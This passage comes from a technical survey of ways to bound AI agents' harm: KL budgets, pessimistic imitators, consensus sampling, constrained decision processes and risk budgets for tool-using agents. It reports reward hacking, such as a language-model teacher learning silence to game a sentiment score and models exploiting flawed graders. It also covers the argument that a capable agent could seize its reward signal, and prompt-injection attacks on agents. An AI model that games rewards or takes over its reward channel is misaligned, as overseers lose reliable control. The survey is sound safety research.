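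The length Δ has four parts: a program for the proxy utility, a program that recognizes the event, a small constant amount of code for the search, and the search's stopping threshold. The utility program is very short if the utility is a sum of rewards. The threshold is v times the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. It is usually tiny, but v can be adjusted so that the threshold takes few bits to write. For a history with a probability of about 2^−1,000,000, the exponent takes about 20 bits, plus a few more for accuracy.

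None of these parts depends on how many steps remain, so taking over the last million steps uses no more of the budget than taking over the last hundred. The safety of the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't affect the bound either. Because divergence adds up over steps, an agent that imitates until the event occurs still has its whole budget at that point.

The theorem shows that a small budget is enough to reach near-maximal proxy utility. Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments, not the theorem, for the claim that this is harmful. Those arguments are that maximizing an imperfect score tends to go badly, and that a capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal.

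### What an exception costs

A 20-bit exception has a weight of about one in a million, like the disaster discussed earlier, so the same limits apply. A budget of 6.9 nats allows the exception in up to about 55% of runs, while a ratio bound of 1,000 allows it in up to 0.1%.

Code for a planning algorithm would probably take more than 20 bits. If it took 1,000 bits, following the exception every time would use 693 nats. An agent with a budget of 6.9 nats could still follow it about 1% of the time, but a ratio bound of 1,000 would keep the probability below 2^−990. A limit on the ratio therefore protects against long exceptions, even though the base policy is only an imitation.

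A constant allowance per step offers less protection on long tasks, because the total grows with every step until it is large enough to permit any exception. At 0.1 nats per token, the lowest rate in the experiments by He and colleagues on copyrighted text, the total reaches 693 nats after about 7,000 tokens.

In the 100-step task, suppose the designers learn the base policy from an operator's records, and the imitator assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the operator choosing only numbers above 0.999 in the next run. An agent with a budget of 6.9 nats can switch to this behaviour in 55% of its runs and gain about 27.5, compared with 10.7 when the designers know the base policy exactly. Over 10,000 steps, the gains would be about 2,750 with the learned policy and 107 with the exact one. The gain with the learned policy grows in proportion to the horizon rather than to its square root.

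The switch uses up budget almost entirely at the start. The first number above 0.999 uses about 6.9 nats, the second 6.2 and the third 0.7. By then the imitator assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the operator having changed, so it predicts more numbers above 0.999, and the remaining 97 use almost no budget. If the base policy were known to draw each number independently, each of those 97 would use another 6.9 nats.

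A whole-run quantilizer with a factor of 1,000 would make the switch in only 0.1% of runs, and its gain would stay at about 9.7. But even for this agent, the guarantee fails relative to the real operator, because the operator would produce 100 numbers above 0.999 with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰ and the agent does so once in 1,000 runs.

### Why more data helps so slowly

As the imitator collects data, it sees more kinds of events, so the agent has to wait for a new one that takes a longer program to recognize. The length of that program is the only part of Δ that has to grow with the amount of training. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to a person last month with the simplest new thing that happened in their second month of life.

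They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Reaching a given step for the first time is an unprecedented event, and some very large step numbers have very short descriptions. After a billion steps of data, for example, step 2³⁰ is still to come, and the exponent 30 takes only about five bits to write. Any agent that runs for as long as its imitator trained will pass a power of two. The theorem also counts events that might come long after any real task has ended, but the example of powers of two shows that the problem doesn't depend on them.

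Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Limiting *total variation distance* instead of KL divergence can make things worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy utility, even if the base policy copies the demonstrator perfectly. A limit of 1% would let the agent carry out a disastrous plan about 1% of the time even if the base policy never would. A finite KL budget would prevent this, because it rules out anything to which the base policy gives zero probability.

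### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model used without further training, wrote the student's replies and also served as the agent's base policy. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

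The researchers first tried a constant KL penalty per token, as developers commonly do. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward far outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything.

They then built a fixed budget into the agent's network. At each token, the network proposes its own distribution and chooses what share of the remaining budget to use. A search then finds the mixture of this distribution and the base policy's whose divergence from the base policy equals that share. After the agent picks a token, the system subtracts the logarithm of the token's likelihood ratio from the budget, so a token that is less likely under the agent's policy than under the base policy adds to the budget. They raised the budget gradually from zero during the first half of training.

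The experiments included three agents trained with a budget of 20 nats and four trained with 10. One of the 10-nat agents was discarded because it earned much less reward than the others. The results therefore describe agents that successfully optimized the score, and don't show how often training produces such agents.

The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get silence in return, and an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget on the first few replies, after which staying silent used little more. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode, which again used budget essentially only once. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for the change of spacing or for reliable silence, but they used almost all of it to move towards silence.

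An agent that always did something the base policy does in one of every 22,000 conversations would diverge from that policy by about 10 nats. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data included a teacher who repeatedly gave no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They inferred that the 10-nat agents were further from real teachers than from Mixtral, though they couldn't measure this.

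GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% against 88.7% | 4.0% against 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% against 84.7% | 29.0% against 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% against 82.3% | 14.3% against 85.7% |

The margins of error, about 2 to 5 percentage points, account for the number of transcripts compared but not for the small number of trained agents.

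The most important result for long tasks came from doubling the episode to 512 tokens and continuing the training with the same total budget. The share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, even though the average divergence per token had halved. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 both average 0.039 nats per token, but the agent with the larger total gave empty replies more often. Cohen and colleagues concluded that developers should watch the total divergence.

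The experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that an agent can push a real language model into a simple pattern with a small, mostly one-time use of the budget. The pattern was silence, which is simple in itself, while the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because a short program can search for whatever scores best. The researchers acknowledged that today's models and training methods were too weak to test for that kind of behaviour directly.

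### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy, the *pessimistic imitator* from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It also gives weights to many models of the demonstrator, but instead of averaging them, it keeps the ones it considers plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

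Suppose three plausible models assign probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0 to turning left, and 0.6, 0.7 and 1 to turning right. The imitator never turns left, turns right with probability 0.6, and asks for help with probability 0.4.

A parameter α determines which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays in this set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does.

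Lowering a base probability raises the agent's likelihood ratio, so an agent within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. For the same reason, if the agent's likelihood ratio to the imitator is at most 1/q, its ratio to the demonstrator is too. If the demonstrator would never do something, an agent with a finite budget will never do it either. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

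In the 100-step task, suppose α is small enough that the imitator still considers the one-in-a-million exception, in which the operator picks only numbers above 0.999. The ordinary model spreads probability evenly over all the numbers, while the exceptional one puts all of it on the top thousandth. The minimum of the two distributions has a total probability of only 0.001, so the imitator asks for help 99.9% of the time. The operator's answer will almost certainly be below 0.999, which rules out the exception. After that one question, the agent can use its 6.9 nats as if it knew the base policy, and gain almost 10.7.

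This works badly if the set of plausible models contains a separate exception for every step, because the imitator then has to ask at all 100 steps and the agent gains nothing. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a similar worst case, in which each answer excludes only one of many nearly identical models.

### How often it asks

Requests for help become less frequent over time. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, w the starting weight of the true model, and A the number of possible actions, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

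expected sum of θₜ³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12)/α³.

The sum of the cubes of θₜ is finite however long the imitator runs, but the imitator may never stop asking, because the sum of the probabilities themselves can be infinite. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop completely.

The bound is far too loose for planning. In the paper's toy example, the demonstrator at a travel agency chooses restaurants for three clients, who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers 531,441 models, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. If the models start with equal weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the demonstrator only about 487 times on average, and no client quit.

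Even rare requests for help add up over a long task. An imitator with a 1% chance of asking at each step has about a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without help, and a 0.004% chance of finishing 1,000. Asking can also raise the likelihood ratio, because the demonstrator's choices come on top of the imitator's own. The ratio can reach 1 + θₜ at each step. With θₜ at 1%, this allows a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps and about 21,000 over 1,000, so the ratio can again multiply over steps unless requests quickly become rare.

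The agent must also be free not to act. If the plausible models disagree completely, the imitator gives every action zero probability, and no policy that always acts can stay within a finite budget. Cohen and colleagues suggest having people take over when the budget doesn't allow the agent to act. They also suggest giving interrupted runs a utility of zero, which encourages the agent to act whenever its budget allows.

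### Why nobody has built one at full scale

If the programs in the collection all run in a limited time, a computer could in principle carry out the procedure. In practice, there are far too many programs to rank, and Cohen and colleagues leave open the question of how to approximate the method tractably. They therefore have no experiments that use this imitator as a base policy.

One substitute is to train several neural networks and use the lowest probability any of them gives. The researchers think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophic outcomes are possible. Networks trained on the same data may share an error, and taking the minimum removes an error only if at least one network avoids it. The researchers would want a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant explanations.

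The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider infeasible in many settings because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. Designers also have to choose α without knowing the true model's starting weight, and the three have no general guidance on how to do so. If α is too large, the imitator may drop the true model, and if α is too small, the imitator asks for help too often.

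Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to people could limit what a superhuman system achieves. They aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" and offer no way to reach the best possible results. They acknowledge that the theorem is about an unrealistic learning algorithm. But they argue that if extremely careful reasoning fails in this way, increasingly careful machine learning might too.

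### Objections and later evidence

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what the demonstrator could not. Another replied that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The first disagreed, saying that people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when they would not have taken the steps that led to it. This is a fair objection to a small budget, and it is stronger against the pessimistic imitator, which removes any action on which the plausible models disagree.

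A third commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier with small changes. The commenter suggested penalizing divergence from the base model at several scales, such as in a summary of the conversation as well as in its tokens. A summary in which the teacher never speaks might look unusual even when each silent reply does not. The commenter noted that someone would have to test whether such summaries are improbable under the base model.

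Cohen and colleagues published the paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. No independent replication of the teacher experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026, though KL penalties were also hard to set in related experiments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model against a weaker judge and evaluating it with a stronger one. It reports similar reward hacking at every penalty weight tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

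A heavier penalty can stop the hacking, but it can also prevent most of the learning. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited a flawed grader in 49.8% of cases under one type of prompt. Increasing the KL penalty suppressed the exploitation, but the model's accuracy then stayed within three percentage points of its level before training. Both experiments used a penalty rather than a fixed total budget, so they don't test the theorem.

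### Caution without a base policy

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), which shares a researcher with the earlier paper, takes a different approach. Its agent maximizes expected reward without staying close to an imitation. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is large. After a long series of good rewards, it believes that trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a great deal. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over until the agent regains confidence. This builds on Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which also inspired the pessimistic imitator and argued informally that a pessimistic agent could outperform a human mentor.

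Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that it does not trigger any sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. But the second result doesn't limit how often the agent may repeat the event afterwards, so it doesn't replace a bound on expected cost.

The agent also relies on its mentors for a long time. In addition to following its safety rule, it hands control to a mentor at random so that it can learn. The probability of such a handover at step t is t^(−1/3), and the handovers slowly get longer. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, the mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 4% after a trillion. The agent makes its predictions using a form of Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run exactly.

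### Agreement among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a method that computers can already run. They didn't design it as an approximation of the pessimistic imitator, but it also favours outputs to which several models give similar probabilities. Designers supply k models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and accepts the output with probability

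average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all k probabilities.

If the algorithm rejects an output, it tries again, and after R rejections it declines to answer. For any set of harmful outputs, the probability that the algorithm produces one is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. With s = 1, the algorithm uses the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to an output, as the pessimistic imitator does.

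One test of consensus sampling used images from two ordinary sources and a third that hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never released one. It returned no image 37% of the time with R = 1, and always returned one with R = 4. The test was deliberately easy, because the third source assigned its own images a probability of one.

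Long tasks are harder because the method relies on overlap between the safe models' output distributions. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between two language models may shrink exponentially as the output gets longer, in which case the algorithm almost always declines to answer. It works better for short, constrained answers such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so risk can accumulate over repeated calls. Kalai and colleagues leave the extension to agents for future work.

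*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds feedback to a related algorithm. If someone judges an output unsafe, then for similar tasks the system stops using the model that gave that output the highest probability. This could reduce repeated failures, but only for harms that someone can recognize.

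## Constrained decision processes with a cumulative cost limit

The guarantees so far cover harms nobody has identified, but they require an agent to give up most of its possible gain. If designers know which harm they fear and can measure it at every step, they can limit it directly without a base policy.

The standard framework for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and incurs a cost c(s, a). It then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The best policy

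maximizes E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over runs and d is the designers' limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, allow several costs, each with its own limit. They also cover tasks with no fixed end, where rewards and costs t steps ahead count only γ^t times as much, for a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Unlike the hidden cost in a quantilizer's guarantee, the cost here is one that the designers have written down and that the agent can take into account.

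### An exact solution for small problems

Without a cost limit, an agent can find the best policy by working backwards from the end of the task, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. A limit on total cost makes the choices in different states depend on each other. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) explains that working backwards then fails, but a *linear program*, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear conditions, still finds the best policy.

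The program solves for the probabilities xₜ(s, a) that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a, rather than searching over policies directly. Together these probabilities form the policy's *occupancy measure*, which describes how the agent divides its time among states and actions. The expected total reward and expected total cost are both linear in x. The reward is the sum of xₜ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all steps, states and actions, and the cost is the same sum with c in place of r.

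The unknowns also have to be non-negative and to describe something a policy could really do. At the first step, they must match the starting probabilities of the states. After that, as *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) sets out, the probability of acting in a state must equal the probability of arriving there:

Σ xₜ₊₁(s′, a′) over all a′ = Σ P(s′ | s, a) xₜ(s, a) over all s and a.

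We recover the policy by dividing xₜ(s, a) by the total probability of being in state s at step t. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the equivalent program for discounted tasks.

The program has one unknown for every combination of step, state and action. If we round the numbers in the 100-step task to two decimals, the task has one state and 101 actions, so the program has 10,100 unknowns, a small problem for a computer. A robot or a language model has far too many states for this method.

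### Why the best policy may have to randomize

Suppose a courier robot has one delivery to make. The fast route earns 10 and has an expected cost of 4, and the slow route earns 6 and costs nothing. The limit on expected cost is 1. Always taking the fast route would break the limit, and always taking the slow one leaves the limit unused. If x is the probability of taking the fast route, the linear program is to

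maximize 10x + 6(1 − x) subject to 4x ≤ 1.

The answer is x = 1/4, which earns 7 on average. No policy that always takes the same route can earn more than 6 within the limit. Even large problems need only a little randomization. Feinberg and Shwartz showed in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) that the amount of randomization in some optimal policies is bounded by the number of constraints.

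The same example shows why designers can't replace the limit with a fixed penalty. If the robot maximizes reward minus λ times cost, the fast route is worth 10 − 4λ and the slow one 6. The robot always takes the fast route if λ is below 1 and always takes the slow one if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 the two routes are worth the same, so only the limit determines the right mixture. This value of λ, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the extra reward the robot could earn for each extra unit of permitted cost.

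### Training with a moving price

With neural networks, developers usually look for the price during training. They train the agent for a while on reward minus λ times cost, measure its average cost, and update

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)),

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses a common version, PPO-Lagrangian, in which the agent learns separate estimates of future reward and future cost.

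The courier's price would tend to hover around 1 while the robot switched back and forth between routes. The robot's average behaviour over training might be close to the right mixture of routes, but its behaviour when training stops might not be.

Achiam and colleagues took a different approach. At each update, their method looks for a policy that raises the reward, is predicted to meet the cost limit, and stays within a small KL divergence δ of the previous policy. They proved that the new policy's expected cost exceeds the limit by at most

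√(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the most by which the new policy's choices in any one state change the expected future cost, judged by the old policy's behaviour from then on. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, so the permitted overshoot grows with the square of the horizon. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it is about 140. If no step costs more than 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so for a task of this length the bound says nothing. Achiam and colleagues nevertheless report that the method enforced its limits on simulated robots.

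### Harms inside and outside the limit

The limit on the named cost is absolute. It doesn't depend on how a base policy behaves or grow with the horizon. Suppose that in the 100-step task each number above 0.9 overheats a machine, which costs 1, and that the limit is 10. The base policy overheats the machine ten times on average, so it just meets the limit. The best agent picks 1 at ten steps and 0.9 at the other 90, for a total of 91 and a gain of 41. Over 1,000 steps, the base policy would overheat the machine 100 times on average. The agent would still overheat it only ten times and would gain 401, compared with 31 for a whole-run quantilizer with a cost factor of 1,000.

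A cumulative cost limit doesn't bound harms that the designers didn't name. If the only named cost is for numbers below 0.1, the agent picks numbers close to 1 at every step, gains nearly 50 and never incurs the cost. Like the unrepaired step-by-step quantilizer, it would trigger any failure that requires all 100 numbers to be extreme. To cover unknown harms in this framework, designers would have to limit the time spent in every state, as Kosoy's algorithm does.

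The cost at each step can depend only on the current state and action, so even when the harm is known, the state must include any history that determines it. If the machine fails after ten high numbers in a row, the state must include the length of the current streak, which multiplies the number of states by about ten. Specifying the harm in Taylor's trading example would require a state that records every trade so far and someone able to recognize a hostile program.

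### Rare but very large costs

A limit on the average cost still allows rare disasters. If the limit is 1, an agent may cause a cost of 1,000 in one run out of 1,000, provided that its other runs have zero cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can also meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions.

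Designers can instead limit the average cost of the worst runs, a measure known as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). For the worst 1% of runs, it is

the minimum over ν of ν + 100 × E[max(0, C − ν)],

where C is the total cost of a run. The best ν is the cost that only 1% of runs exceed. With a limit of 1 on this quantity, the agent may cause the 1,000-unit disaster in at most one run out of 100,000, a hundred times less often than before.

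CVaR also gives a tighter version of the quantilizer's guarantee for a cost that designers can measure. An agent with a whole-run ratio bound of 1,000 can have an expected cost as high as the base policy's average cost over its worst thousandth of runs, but no higher. Suppose 1% of the base policy's runs cost 5 and the rest cost nothing. The average cost is 0.05, so the usual bound is 1,000 times that, or 50. The worst thousandth of runs cost 5 each, so the agent's expected cost can't exceed 5.

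A still stricter requirement, called an *almost-sure* limit, is that a run must have zero probability of exceeding the limit. In the courier example, this rules out the fast route completely and lowers the average reward from 7 to 6.

### Plans that stop looking optimal midway

Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) describes another weakness of expectation limits. The plan that is best at the start may no longer look best once it is under way. Chong, Miller and Adaska work through his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. With probability one half, it enters a branch where it has no choices and is in a bad state 20% of the time. Otherwise, it chooses between option A, which earns 10 per step, and option B, which earns 20 per step but puts the agent in a bad state 10%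 of the time.

Choosing B would bring the overall average to (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, so the best plan is to choose A. But an agent that started at the decision would choose B, because 10% is within the limit. An agent following the original plan therefore rejects the better option because of a branch that can no longer happen.

Chong and colleagues show that the plan remains optimal if the limit changes along the way. The unlucky branch exceeds the 12.5% limit by 7.5 percentage points. This branch is as likely as reaching the decision, so the limit at the decision falls by the same amount, to 5%.

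The limit can also become too loose to constrain behavior. In another of their examples, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average, and lives carefully enough to leave 10 percentage points of slack. If the chance of winning the lottery is below one in 11, the best policy after a win is to squander the money, because such a rare event hardly affects the average. An agent under an expectation limit can do anything in sufficiently rare situations, as it can under a divergence budget averaged over observations.

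Haviv recommended applying the limit to every run separately, which removes the inconsistency. But in his own example, no policy can meet that limit, because the unlucky branch alone breaks it. Chong and colleagues suggested limiting only the consequences of decisions the agent can still make, in which case the agent would choose B.

### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, make the limit part of the agent's situation. The state includes a balance z that starts at d and changes after each step to

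zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ,

where γ is the discount factor for costs. Without discounting, the agent simply subtracts each cost from the balance. If the balance falls below zero, the agent receives a large fixed penalty at every remaining step.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the modified task. The state now contains everything the agent needs to know about its past costs, so it can again plan by working backwards from the end, and the plan stays optimal partway through the task. With an infinite penalty, any optimal policy whose expected penalty is finite stays within the limit with probability one. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so the guarantee is approximate.

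In the 100-step task, the balance starts at 10 and falls by 1 each time the agent picks a number above 0.9. The agent can pick 1 until the balance reaches zero and 0.9 after that. It gains 41, the same as under the expectation limit, because the environment is deterministic.

Sootla and colleagues trained five agents with each method and, in most tasks, tested each agent on 100 runs. In a task that required swinging up a pendulum while avoiding a dangerous angle, three standard algorithms with the added balance stayed within the limit on every run, while the Lagrangian versions and constrained policy optimization exceeded it on some. In a double-pendulum task, those last two approaches met the limit on average by prioritizing safety from some starting positions and performance from others.

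In Safety Gym, a harder set of simulated robot tasks, a few runs still broke the limit. Most runs earned as much as the Lagrangian agent's, but a few earned so little that the average was lower. CVaR limits were a reasonable substitute in Safety Gym but failed in a task with a robot arm. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but they increased again at 10,000 and above, probably because such large numbers made training unstable. Sootla and colleagues add that their method does not prevent violations during training and that each additional limit enlarges the state.

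Once the balance is negative, their penalty is the same for every action, so the agent has no reason to avoid doing more harm. Designers can fix this by ending the run. *SeqRoute* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a small or a large language model should answer each message in a conversation, and ends the session when the budget runs out. The system keeps the remaining budget in the state, partly to avoid the instability of a moving price.

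*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calculates in advance whether the remaining budget is enough to finish safely, and removes actions that would leave too little. This guards against a case that a simple balance check misses, where an agent is still within its budget but can no longer avoid exceeding it.

### Costs that a model has to learn

A program can't count harmful sentences the way it can count overheated machines, so *Safe RLHF* (2023) learns the cost from human judgements. People compare pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The developers train a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. A Lagrange multiplier then combines the two scores while the language model trains.

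*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how this line of work replaced a limit on every response with a limit on the average, which is easier to train on. The learned costs can be negative. If a harmful response scores 5 and a harmless one −1, a model that gives one harmful response in six has an average cost of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces the plain average with a limit that must hold with high confidence.

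Keeping a learned score within its limit is fairly easy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) combines a reward model and a cost model to choose among 20 responses from a small Llama model. The average cost met every achievable limit and stayed close to the limit as it tightened.

A harder problem is that the cost score can be wrong. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines agents that choose the highest-reward response among those that a learned safety filter accepts. Some unsafe responses pass the filter, and if they also earn high rewards, selection favours them. Suppose one response in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and scores higher than any safe one. Best-of-1,000 would then choose an unsafe response 63% of the time. Selection exploits errors in the cost model just as it exploits errors in the reward model,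 and a limit on the cost score doesn't prevent this. A likelihood ratio bound limits how much selection can amplify such errors, but it doesn't remove those already in the base policy.

### When the cost score is biased

A cost model can also undermine a limit without being exploited. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about text and images. Training imposed two 10% limits, one on harmful answers to dangerous requests and one on refusals of harmless requests. Another small model estimated the probability of each, and two Lagrange multipliers responded to the averages of those estimates.

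Models of this kind are usually good at ranking responses, but enforcing a limit also requires their average score to be accurate. If the scorer overstates a rate by b, the multiplier steers the true rate towards d − b. Han's scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so the limit of 10% became a target of −6%. The penalty for refusing kept rising even though the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests, which weakened the limit on harm. Han corrected the averages with about 200 labelled examples for each question and kept the original scores for ranking responses.

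| Training method | Harmful answers to new adversarial requests | Refusals of new harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits with uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits with corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

These are averages over three training runs. The harmless requests in the table were 100 questions chosen because they look risky. On 400 harmless questions, the corrected model refused at most 2%, and its general ability did not change.

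GRPO, the training algorithm Han used, normally divides each reward by the spread of rewards among answers to the same question. A higher multiplier raises the penalty and the spread by the same factor, so it doesn't change what the model learns. With this normalization, training under the limits produced 10.2% harmful answers, more than training without limits. Han avoided the problem by normalizing the reward and the cost separately. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots under a cumulative cost limit, does the same.

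The model can still exceed the limit on requests it did not see in training. On HADES, a set of attacks new to the model, the share of harmful answers fell from 28.9% to 12.8%, still above the limit of 10%. In runs with a well-calibrated scorer and a limit of 5%, 6.5% of answers to new requests were harmful. Han's experiments also covered only single answers, so no cost accumulated over multiple steps.

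### Budgets for agents that use tools

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a cumulative harm limit for language model agents. Its system gives an entire task one risk budget. Before each step, the system generates several possible outcomes of the proposed action and scores the risk of each using a set of rules and a language model. It averages the scores of the worst outcomes, with extra weight on the highest, and compares the result with the remaining budget. If the risk is too high, it undoes the step and tries another action. After repeated failures, it ends the task with a fixed safe reply.

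In the main tests, attackers inserted malicious instructions into either the user's request or the data that the agent retrieved. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the system reduced the success rate of attacks through the user's request from 69.8% to 48.4%, and of attacks through retrieved data from 63.2% to 42.3%. Performance without an attack rose from 92.0% to 94.8%. On AgentDojo, another test of tool-using agents, the success rate of attacks on the same model fell from 6.8% to 1.4%, and the share of useful work completed stayed at about 76%.

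Replacing the tail measure with an ordinary average raised the success rate of the first kind of attack on GPT-5.2 to 77.8%, and removing the budget raised it to 81.3%. Both rates are higher than with no defence, so something besides the missing part must have changed. The comparisons still suggest that an average misses many dangerous steps. But almost half of the attacks in the main test succeeded against the full system, far from the almost-sure limit in the mathematics. The budget limits only the total risk that the scorer measures, and the check covers only the next step.

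Budgets are more dependable when software can measure the cost exactly. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) sets hard limits on an agent's tool calls and generated text, and subtracts each use from a running balance. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) instead minimizes cost subject to a required level of reliability, and reports total costs up to 30% lower than those of earlier cost-aware methods.

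Stating a limit in the prompt is much less effective than enforcing it in software. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under explicit rules, every model broke at least one rule in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87%. The resource limits that models broke most often were those on the number of tool calls. Extended reasoning helped GPT-5.1 keep to limits on particular tools but made it more likely to exceed the limit on total calls, possibly because it explored more.

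### Violations in longer episodes

Longer tasks give agents more chances to break a rule. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with at most four exchanges between an attacker and an agent, then with at most ten, with no cumulative limit in either case. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4% overall, and from 62.9% to 80.0% in scenarios designed to reveal errors that build up over several steps.

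Agents can also violate rules when nobody is attacking them. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that break a safety rule the user stated many turns earlier, which GPT-5.5 did in 11.5% of cases. The paper also proves that a violation becomes certain in the long run unless the risk at each step falls quickly enough for the sum of the risks to stay finite.

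For example, if the risk at step t is 1/(t + 1), the agent has a 99% chance of breaking the rule within 100 steps, although by then the risk per step is only about 1%. If the risk is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the chance of a violation never exceeds 50%, however long the task is. A cumulative limit would force the risk down similarly. If every violation has a cost of 1 and the expected total may not exceed 0.01, the chance of any violation during the task is at most 1%, so an agent with 100 steps can average a risk of only 0.01% per step.

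Shen and colleagues defend their agents by reminding them of the rules that apply to the current action, then using a separate program to check the action before it takes effect. They don't train the agents to meet a cumulative cost limit.

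## Limits on how often each state may be visited

Limiting how often the agent may visit each state suits harm that nobody has identified but that adds up as the agent moves through its environment. The approach assumes that each state does some unknown amount of damage per visit and that the total damage is the sum over all visits. If that holds, the guarantee doesn't weaken as the task gets longer. A cumulative cost limit covers only the harms that designers can name, while a limit on whole runs covers every harm but allows little improvement.

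### One limit per state

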